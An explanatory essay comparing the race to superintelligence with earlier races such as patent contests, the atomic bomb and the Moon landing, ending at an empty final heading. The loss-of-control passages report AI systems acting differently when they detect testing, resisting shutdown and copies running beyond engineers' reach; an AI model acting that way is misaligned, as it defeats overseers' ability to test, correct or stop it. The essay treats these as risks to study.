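# The race to superintelligence compared with earlier technology races, and the strategic discrediting of safety work

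## What a technology race is, and how earlier races ran

The race to superintelligence is the competition among companies, and among states, to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead it, with Chinese developers behind them. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), the top recommendation of a US congressional commission on China in 2024 was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to develop AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks.

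People also argue about how dangerous AI is. Safety work is the research, testing and rule-making meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Strategically discrediting it means attacking it, or the people who do it, for some gain other than a better understanding of the risk, roughly as tobacco companies attacked the evidence on smoking. Plenty of doubt about AI danger is honest, and outsiders often cannot tell honest doubt from a strategic attack.

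A technology race is a contest in which the first to reach a technology gets a reward that later arrivals do not, as when two drug companies pursue the same patent. In an arms race, rivals keep adding to their military strength in response to each other, and there is no finish line. The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear warheads this way for decades, at times because Americans believed in bomber and missile gaps that did not exist. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably.

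Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A program that outdid the best physicists, lawyers, programmers and generals at their own work would qualify, but one that only beat chess grandmasters would not. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* gives the example of a system that is meant to pick strawberries but learns from its training to pick the nearest red object, and later picks red peppers as well. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. For example, engineers might order a system to shut down while copies of it keep running on machines they cannot reach.

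In economics, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. If two shops both open on Sundays and each would lose customers by closing alone, both stay open even if both owners would like the day off. An externality, another term from economics, is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it, such as smoke from a factory. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the idea of an externality to AI companies, each of which gains from arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its hurry adds.

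### The patent race

Economists began building formal models of technology races around 1980, with a patent, an exclusive right to an invention for a number of years, as the prize. In Loury's model, from *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), several identical firms chase one invention. Each firm spends a sum x once, at the start, which determines its rate of discovery, h(x). At a rate of 0.4 a year, a firm has a chance of roughly 0.4/365 of making the discovery on any given day, provided nobody has made it already. The first firm to succeed takes a prize worth V. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) restates the model and sets every other firm's payoff at zero.

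To find what a firm can expect, take the chance that nobody has succeeded by some date, which shrinks exponentially at the sum of all the firms' rates. Multiply it by the firm's own rate, which gives the chance of winning at just that moment. Multiply again by V, marked down at a yearly discount rate r because money that comes later is worth less. Adding this up over all possible dates and subtracting what the firm spent gives its expected profit:

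V · h(x) / (r + sum of all firms' rates) − x

Each firm's expected profit has its rivals' rates in the denominator, so it falls when any rival spends more. This loss is an externality because the firm doing the spending has no reason to care about it.

To illustrate the effect, suppose there are two firms, h(x) is the square root of x, r is 0.1 a year and V is $1.3 billion. If one firm's rate is a and its rival's is b, the firm spends a² billion dollars and picks a to maximise 1.3a/(0.1 + a + b) − a². Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.3(0.1 + b)/(0.1 + a + b)² = 2a. The firms are identical, so in equilibrium a equals b, and each firm's rate is about 0.40. Each spends about $0.16 billion.

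If the two firms agree to maximise their joint profit, they pick the common rate a that makes 2.6a/(0.1 + 2a) − 2a² as large as possible, which satisfies 0.13 = 2a(0.1 + 2a)². The rate drops to about 0.22, and each firm spends about 0.05, less than a third as much as before. The expected profits show that the agreement is not stable.

| | Rival spends 0.05 | Rival spends 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
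| Firm spends 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm choosing between these two sums earns more by spending 0.16. Each firm therefore ends up with 0.42, when each could have had 0.48 if both had spent the smaller sum. Racing cuts the expected wait for the discovery from about 2.3 years to 1.25. This raises the prize's discounted value by just under 0.10, but the two firms' extra spending comes to just over 0.22.

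The reason, according to *Distributional Competition* (2026), is that a firm values "winning the full patent prize", while a planner would count only how much sooner the discovery comes than it would have anyway. If a rival would have found the drug next year, finding it this year is worth one extra year of the drug to society and the whole patent to the winner. More entrants make the rush worse. With a third firm in the example, each firm spends a little less, about 0.14, but total spending rises and the expected wait drops to about 0.9 years. Loury found that this pattern holds in general and that too many firms enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that research in a market can move too fast.

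Only the firms or their shareholders pay for the duplicated laboratories, and patients get their drug a year sooner. The duplication may even benefit society. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, reports that studies have found research returns more to society than to the firm that pays for it. If so, firms would do too little research without a race, and a race pushes them to do more. The calculation above cannot show whether society benefits overall, because it counts only the firms' profits.

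The loser of a patent race loses its stake but keeps everything else, including its staff, its other products and whatever it learned, and it can enter another race the following year. Gilbert also notes that patents give only weak protection in many industries and that competitors can find legal ways around them, so the loser often keeps more than it would in the model.

In Loury's model, a firm's chance of success today does not depend on its past work, so no firm can be ahead and the contest is not strictly a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) makes this criticism and presents a model in which experience accumulates. If the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay in to the end, the firm that starts slightly earlier can drive the other out at once. Both firms can foresee that the leader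 will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against competition, so the follower has no reason to spend money trying to get there.

The follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of overtaking the leader. It might get lucky in an early stage of the work, or it might catch up before the leader notices. In one version of the model, each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, which is enough to keep them competing. The competition disappears as the delay shrinks to zero, so secrecy can prolong a race that would end if the firms could see each other's progress immediately.

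Harris and Vickers reached a different result in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, while both sides are still racing, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. Laboratory evidence for this is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the model and found that leaders mostly did not outspend followers who were close behind. A later experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025) matched the theory more closely, with effort highest when the two players were level and lowest among those behind. I would not rely much on either experiment, since players in a laboratory have little at stake.

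None of these models includes accidents, so the worst that can happen to a firm is that it wastes its money. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds a disaster that would strike all the firms at once. The question then becomes how far the firms push the technology before they stop.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. German scientists had split the uranium atom in 1938, the country had physicists as eminent as Werner Heisenberg, and many refugees from Hitler working in Britain and America thought it might be two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence on the German programme, but assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans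 knew and had acted on it. His fear seems to have been genuine, though it also suited his wish to speed up his own project.

At about the same time, the Germans decided the opposite and kept their work at the scale of research. They judged that a bomb would take an immense effort, that they could not spare the resources for it during the war, and that nobody else was likely to manage it either.

The Allies found this out slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, partly because Heisenberg's movements were so easy to follow. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat the matter as closed while other explanations remained possible. He had set up a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the advancing armies and seize German laboratories, papers and scientists.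 In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves was not satisfied until the spring of 1945, when his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore in a German salt mine.

For more than two years, the Americans raced against a German programme that was not trying to build a bomb. This is close to the case that Fudenberg and colleagues modelled, where a delay in seeing the rival's position keeps a contest going. The delay had an even stronger effect in war, because wrongly assuming that Hitler had no bomb was far more dangerous than wrongly assuming that he had one.

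Work on the atomic bomb did not slow when the German threat faded. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. The bomb's purpose changed from deterring Hitler to attacking Japan, which everyone involved knew could not build its own. The Soviet Union was also turning from an ally into the next rival. In March 1945 American bombers destroyed a plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because it was in the zone Soviet troops were going to occupy.

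Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, is the well-known exception. He said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he had joined so that the Allies could threaten retaliation and nobody would use the weapon. In the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

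The colleagues who stayed most often told Rotblat that they were curious to see whether their calculations would come true. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed that most had no scruples and were content to leave the decision to other people. Before he left, security officers produced a thick file that portrayed him as a Soviet spy. Their chief admitted that it was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody at the laboratory why he was going.

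Rotblat's motives for leaving may have been mixed. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. They were in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists on their team, and Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality. He also stayed for most of a year after the remark that shocked him. But neither point explains why so few others left, and his account of his colleagues' motives could be accurate even if his own were mixed.

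The project also produced an early scare about a shared hazard, a risk that any one racer can create for everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and setting off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Compton. The two agreed that they needed further experiments to be sure, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

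Nobody ran those experiments before the first test in July 1945. The scientists had Bethe's estimates instead, and Teller and two colleagues wrote up a full analysis only in 1946. A reaction can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away, and they calculated that the losses always exceed the gains. They called the ratio of the two the safety factor. In the early 1950s, with much larger bombs on the way, researchers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The nuclei fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

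In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the risk of ignition had been higher than three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million and quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that no meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe answered that Compton had made it up. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's view that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. In a 1982 interview that appears in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said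 he had not believed in it from the first minute.

Bethe was right about the physics, but the way the decision was made is less comforting. A few men inside a secret project judged a risk to everyone alive, with no outside check and no limit agreed beforehand. If Compton meant his figure, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people, not counting later generations. Still, the scientists did stop to ask about the risk in the middle of a war they thought they might lose, and Compton at least said he would have given up the bomb. They also had a great advantage, because known physics could answer the question.

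From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. Even this four-year monopoly did not give it a decisive advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. The Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. In August 1949 it tested its own bomb, with the help of designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos.

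The American nuclear monopoly may have failed to bring dominance only because American leaders chose not to threaten war while they could, but their small stockpile and the size of the Soviet army also gave them practical reasons for that choice. An arms race followed, and the United States, which had won the technology race, ended up in more danger than before that race started. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers.

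### The Moon

The Moon race had a different kind of prize. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first man into space on April 12, 1961. Kennedy wanted a contest in space that the United States could win. His advisers picked a Moon landing largely because it needed a far bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would matter little. In May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

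The winner of the race to the Moon would gain prestige at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for the allegiance of newly independent countries. The Moon had no obvious military use, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred any state from claiming it as territory. The United States spent about $25 billion on the Apollo programme, roughly ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project before adjusting for inflation. At the peak in 1966, NASA took more than 4 percent of the federal budget, and some 400,000 people worked on Apollo.

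The public deadline put everyone under pressure. By late 1965 the Apollo programme's director was complaining to the spacecraft's main contractor about delays, rising costs and poor workmanship. The capsule for the first crewed flight reached Florida in 1966 with a long list of changes still to make. On January 27, 1967, the day the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the capsule on the launch pad when a spark, probably from faulty wiring, started a fire. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and contained a lot of material that burns fiercely in oxygen. The hatch opened inwards, and pressure from the fire held it shut. All three astronauts died within minutes. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket was unfuelled.

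NASA then flew no crew for about twenty months. Engineers built a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin air at launch to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. NASA stayed in the race during the pause, making the first uncrewed flight of its giant Saturn V rocket. In April 1967 the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 despite known faults in the craft, and Vladimir Komarov died when it crashed. The Soviet Union then also stopped flying crews for a year and a half.

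The fire supports the view that races corrupt safety, though the pause that followed suggests that racers can still correct themselves. But the pause came after three deaths and under unusually favorable conditions. The danger was obvious, its causes could be traced and fixed, the deadline was almost three years away, and the rival was grounded for most of the same period. The pressure later returned. In August 1968, with the lunar lander running late and American intelligence reporting that the Soviets might soon send men around the Moon, NASA's managers decided to send the second crewed Apollo flight into lunar orbit. It would launch on a Saturn V, a rocket that had never carried people and had suffered engine failures on its previous flight. The risky flight succeeded, and in July 1969 two Americans walked on the Moon.

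The Soviet Union lost very little by losing the race to the Moon. Its Moon rocket failed on all four launches, and for twenty years it denied having been in the race. It kept its missiles and its place as a space power, and moved on to space stations. The Americans made their last Moon landing in December 1972, and nobody went back for the next fifty years.

### Electricity and the car

Most important technologies have had no such finish line. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity and the car as examples where it is hard to name a winner in any sense that matters. Thomas Edison grew rich from electric power, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded companies that are still important, but so are later entrants such as Toyota and Tesla.

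Edison opened power stations in both London and New York in 1882, so the technology crossed borders from the start. Within about a decade, his rivals' alternating current was displacing his own system, despite his warnings that it was deadly. Electricity still spread slowly because it needed new wires. About half of American homes had it by the mid-1920s, but a decade later only about one farm in ten did.

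George Selden tried to claim the whole American car market with a patent on the automobile, which he obtained in 1895. An association of manufacturers collected royalties on it, but Ford refused to pay, and in 1911 a court ruled that Ford owed Selden nothing because its engine was of a different type. By 1930 Americans had about 23 million cars, and crashes were killing about 30,000 people a year. Those deaths happened a few at a time across the country, and carmakers and governments had decades to learn from them.

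One weakness in the argument is that an early lead in an ordinary technology can still matter in a war. Detroit's mastery of mass production mattered a great deal when its factories switched to making tanks and aircraft after 1941. But that advantage came from the size of an industry that had taken decades to build, and owed little to who had made the first car. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* contrasts cars with nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have, whereas a slightly worse car still gets its driver to work.

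| Case | Prize | Fate of the loser | Who bears an accident | How visible progress was | How fast it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent race (in the models) | Exclusive right to an invention | Loses its spending, keeps its other business | No accidents in the standard models | Open in some models, delayed in others | Held back by the patent, unless rivals find a way around it |
| Atomic bomb | A weapon nobody else had | Germany lost the war by other means; the Soviet Union caught up | Workers and people nearby; everyone, had the air been able to ignite | Almost hidden, though spies got through | Soviet Union in 4 years, Britain in 7, France in 15, China in 19 |
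| Moon landing | Prestige | Embarrassment; kept its rockets and turned to space stations | The crew | American work mostly public, Soviet work secret | No other country landed people in the next fifty years |
| Electricity | Profits for several firms | Adopted the better system or merged | Users and line workers | Public | Across borders at once; decades to reach most homes |
| Car | Profits for many firms | Copied, improved or went out of business | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | Public | Decades |

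## What is new when the prize is superintelligence

### Who is racing at the end of 2026

American companies have built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens in China, where the front-runner keeps changing.

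In late November 2026 the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts China's recent lag at three to six months and reports that it may be growing to nine.

Other measurements make the race look closer. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched American ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In October DeepSeek's newest model came within 3 percent of Anthropic's on the LiveBench test, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported.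 Stanford University's yearly AI Index had already called the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). But a small difference in test scores is a poor guide to how long the weaker side will need to catch up, so the lag in months is more useful for judging a race. On Epoch AI's index, China has never drawn level.

American companies also have better access to computing power, because Washington restricts exports of the best chips. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that Huawei's main AI chip cost two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware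 reports that one such company, Zhipu, has apparently delayed new models as a result, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. China's great strength is electricity. By Aschenbrenner's count, it added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

The American government describes AI development as a race. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 opens with a contest for "global dominance", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson report in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). But the government has also let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that American policy does not consistently match the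 talk of a race. The Chinese government treats AI as a major priority, but observers disagree about whether it is pursuing superintelligence.

### A prize that would outweigh all others

Those who want the United States to race usually argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. In the best-known version of this argument, Aschenbrenner's, superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each more capable than the best human ones. Working on weapons day and night, they could make a century of military progress in under ten years. Robots would meanwhile build factories that made more robots, so the leading country could also outproduce everyone else. A lead of one to three years in AI would then become a lead of decades in weapons.

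Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of decades matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and about as numerous as the American-led coalition. But the coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

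Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner also has to explain how the leader in the race could defeat a country that has them. He thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got away. The leader could then disarm a nuclear power without suffering much damage. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb also raised hopes of dominance, which came to little. The new claim is that superintelligence would neutralize the nuclear weapons that now deter great powers from attacking each other.

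The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite having a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population. To escape the threat, an attacker would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

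A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them together. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the whole plan would have about a 37 percent chance. Backups could improve those odds, but the attacker could not test whether they were enough. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, its rival could smuggle small bombs into its cities along drug-smuggling routes or hide them on the seabed.

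Fearon also thinks some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the choice. A brilliant drone design is useless until factories produce it and soldiers learn to use it. He concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds, and that a sudden one-sided gain in hacking might help a conventional attack for a while.

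Much of this disagreement is about time. The defenders in Fearon's argument need time to hide weapons and disconnect their command systems, while the attackers in Aschenbrenner's need time to build drones and interceptors. The defenders will see the threat coming if factories take years to build, but they may be too late if robots can build them in months. Nobody has evidence on how fast a superintelligence could build things. But defenders can start early, which favours Fearon's argument. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, apparently because it worried about American missile defences.

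A lead could also be large without being decisive. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but did not get the governments it wanted. In the 1950s it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union but did not attack. If an American government would not use its lead against China, it has little reason to run great risks to get one. Aschenbrenner would use the lead to negotiate. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer a share of the benefits, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would let things get that far without starting a war.

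A commentary from LawAI presents a dilemma. If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it does not, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins. The second half is less persuasive, because a government that expected deterrence to fail might still badly want to be on the stronger side when it did.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that there is nothing to win in the AI race. The Moon race ended when somebody landed, but they say AI has no finish line and each new capability brings only a temporary edge. A lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission, and they argue that politicians who want this should tell the public so. This is a good argument about today's AI, but it does not show that a race for superintelligence would lack a finish line. Near the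 end of their article, they allow that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and object instead that it would be too dangerous to build before anyone can align it.

### Research that speeds itself up

Unlike a bomb, an AI system can help design its successor. If AI took over most of the research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. According to *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, this is the one case in which AI would resemble the atomic bomb more than the car. A country six months behind could find overnight that its rival had fusion power and starships.

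Whether a lead grows depends on how the pace of progress changes over time. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. The table gives the leader's research ability as a multiple of the follower's under three assumptions, with months counted from the leader's start.

| How research ability grows | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same amount every six months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
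| By doubling every six months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| By doubling, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The leader pulls away only in the last row. That pattern cannot go on for long, because it would reach infinity in month 12. The leader's gain therefore depends on how far it gets before something slows it down.

Arbel and Tokson expect the slowdown to come early. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and each further gain in AI has required multiplying the computing power. Shortages of chips and electricity would soon slow research, and China may be better able to supply the electricity. They write that rivals will catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves, unless self-improvement is exponential. The table suggests that the case for a runaway lead is weaker still, because even steady exponential growth leaves the leader's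 relative advantage unchanged.

Faster progress could still make a delay of the same length a bigger setback. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it rises about 8 points in seven months, roughly the difference Epoch AI reports between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI tripled the pace of research, the frontier would rise more than 24 points in the same time.

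Feedback of this kind has precedents. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and in the patent race that Fudenberg and colleagues modelled, a small head start in experience could drive the other firm out. But no earlier technology could have replaced the researchers. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that AI agents do, though they also cite sceptics who doubt that one will happen.

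### How leads are lost

Followers in AI have several ways to catch up with less work than the leader did. The simplest is to read the leader's published research. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Sometimes followers only need to know that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It kept the method secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too.

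Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly generated responses that identify it as ChatGPT. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

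Theft could do more damage than in earlier races. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, notes in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google. Aschenbrenner thinks a spy could pass on the most important training methods in a one-hour call. A copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system, would be even more useful to a thief. The Soviet Union couldn't use the bomb designs Klaus Fuchs gave it until it had made plutonium, which took years, but anyone with enough computers could run stolen weights.

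Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. These leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn only by practice. AI runs on those chips, so part of the American lead is durable.

Leaks have not closed the gap, which has stayed at four months or more on Epoch AI's index since 2023, despite years of open publication and weak security. It may be growing now that American companies are hiding their models' reasoning and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. The United States tightened the rules on renting chips at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which change matters more. A company can also keep its best model in house, where outsiders cannot distil it, though they might still steal it. Espionage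 and distillation seem to shorten leads without erasing them. Whether the remaining months matter depends on how fast AI research can speed itself up, which is still unsettled.

### A danger that the winner shares

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an American race against China. The United States could lose. The race could also start a war, perhaps because automated weapons left leaders too little time to think or because one side feared that the other was about to pull ahead. Both dangers are familiar from past arms races. The new danger is loss of control, in which "AI itself wins the race".

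Training rewards a system for what it does, and developers mostly cannot see why it does it. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in the laboratory but quite different behaviour outside it. Frontier systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and some act differently when they notice. A system would achieve almost any aim better if it stayed switched on and had more resources, so it would have reason to resist a shutdown. It could harm people without hating them. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared people's position to that of ants whose hill lies in the way of a hydroelectric project.

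The argument is weakest on how likely any of this is. In a large 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These are opinions about the future, and the question was not limited to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a review from the same year whose author found it hard to be very confident that the danger was large or that it did not exist. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI as a threat in its own right, and asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. That is a fair reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show how large the danger is.

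Earlier technology races also carried shared dangers. During the Second World War, there were fears that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and a nuclear war could ruin the side that won it. But known physics could settle whether the atmosphere would ignite, and a nuclear war starts only if somebody launches a weapon. A superintelligence could escape its makers' control on the day they succeeded in building it, without any action by an enemy. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, pointed out in Time in 2023 that one side in an arms race can, at least in theory, get ahead and win. If the AI might win instead, hurrying can be the losing move. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because somebody less careful might.

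Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous and sees this as another reason to be ahead. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its computing power to alignment. With a two-month lead it would have to rush. The present average lead of seven months is much closer to two months than to two years, and a six-month pause would use up nearly all of it.

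Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise says that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. If no lead ever seems large enough to justify slowing down, being ahead does nothing for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment, so it might not use even a comfortable lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner's plan depends heavily on what governments choose to do, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

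### Progress that is hard to count

During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos and bombers from the air. AI is mostly software, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disagree about who is ahead, and warn that two countries might go to war because each thinks it would probably win.

Earlier technology races also involved secrecy, as the German bomb programme and the Soviet Moon programme showed. In some ways AI is easier to follow than either, since companies release models that anyone can test. Brundage also notes in the Perry World House volume that a handful of companies make most of the advanced chips and that large data centres are easy to spot. Governments can therefore make informed guesses about one another's computing power.

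A count of chips leaves a lot out, as Brundage explains. A company may use a data centre in another country, and an outsider who finds the building still cannot easily tell what the computers inside are doing. Better training methods can also get more out of the same chips. AI seems to differ from the bomb in this respect, because the Manhattan Project could not double its output of uranium without more equipment or time, but an AI developer might make a comparable gain with a new algorithm. Satellite images would not show that gain, and neither would public rankings, which cover only the models that companies have chosen to release.

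### Private companies in the lead

Governments ran the races to the atomic bomb and the Moon, although private contractors built much of the equipment. In AI, companies decide what to build and own the result. Companies also led in electricity and cars, but it is more unusual for them to lead in a technology that might decide the outcome of wars. Brundage expects AI companies to stay in the lead, with governments helping through subsidies, security and faster approval of data centres.

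The companies' interests differ from the public's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, as Grace writes in Time, but researchers and investors seeking fame or money may care a great deal. Arbel and Tokson also call the companies' networked data centres softer targets for theft than the classified sites that hold nuclear secrets.

Many of these companies are competing for customers. China has more than 1,100 language models, and a price war may keep its AI industry unprofitable until 2030, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited by Mint. Arbel and Tokson doubt that any company can win such a market permanently. AI models don't become much more useful to each customer as others join, as a telephone network does, and people switch between models for a lower price or a faster answer. This makes a lasting monopoly in chatbots less likely, but it matters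 less for a company that kept a superintelligence to itself and used it for research.

### Whether racing defeats itself

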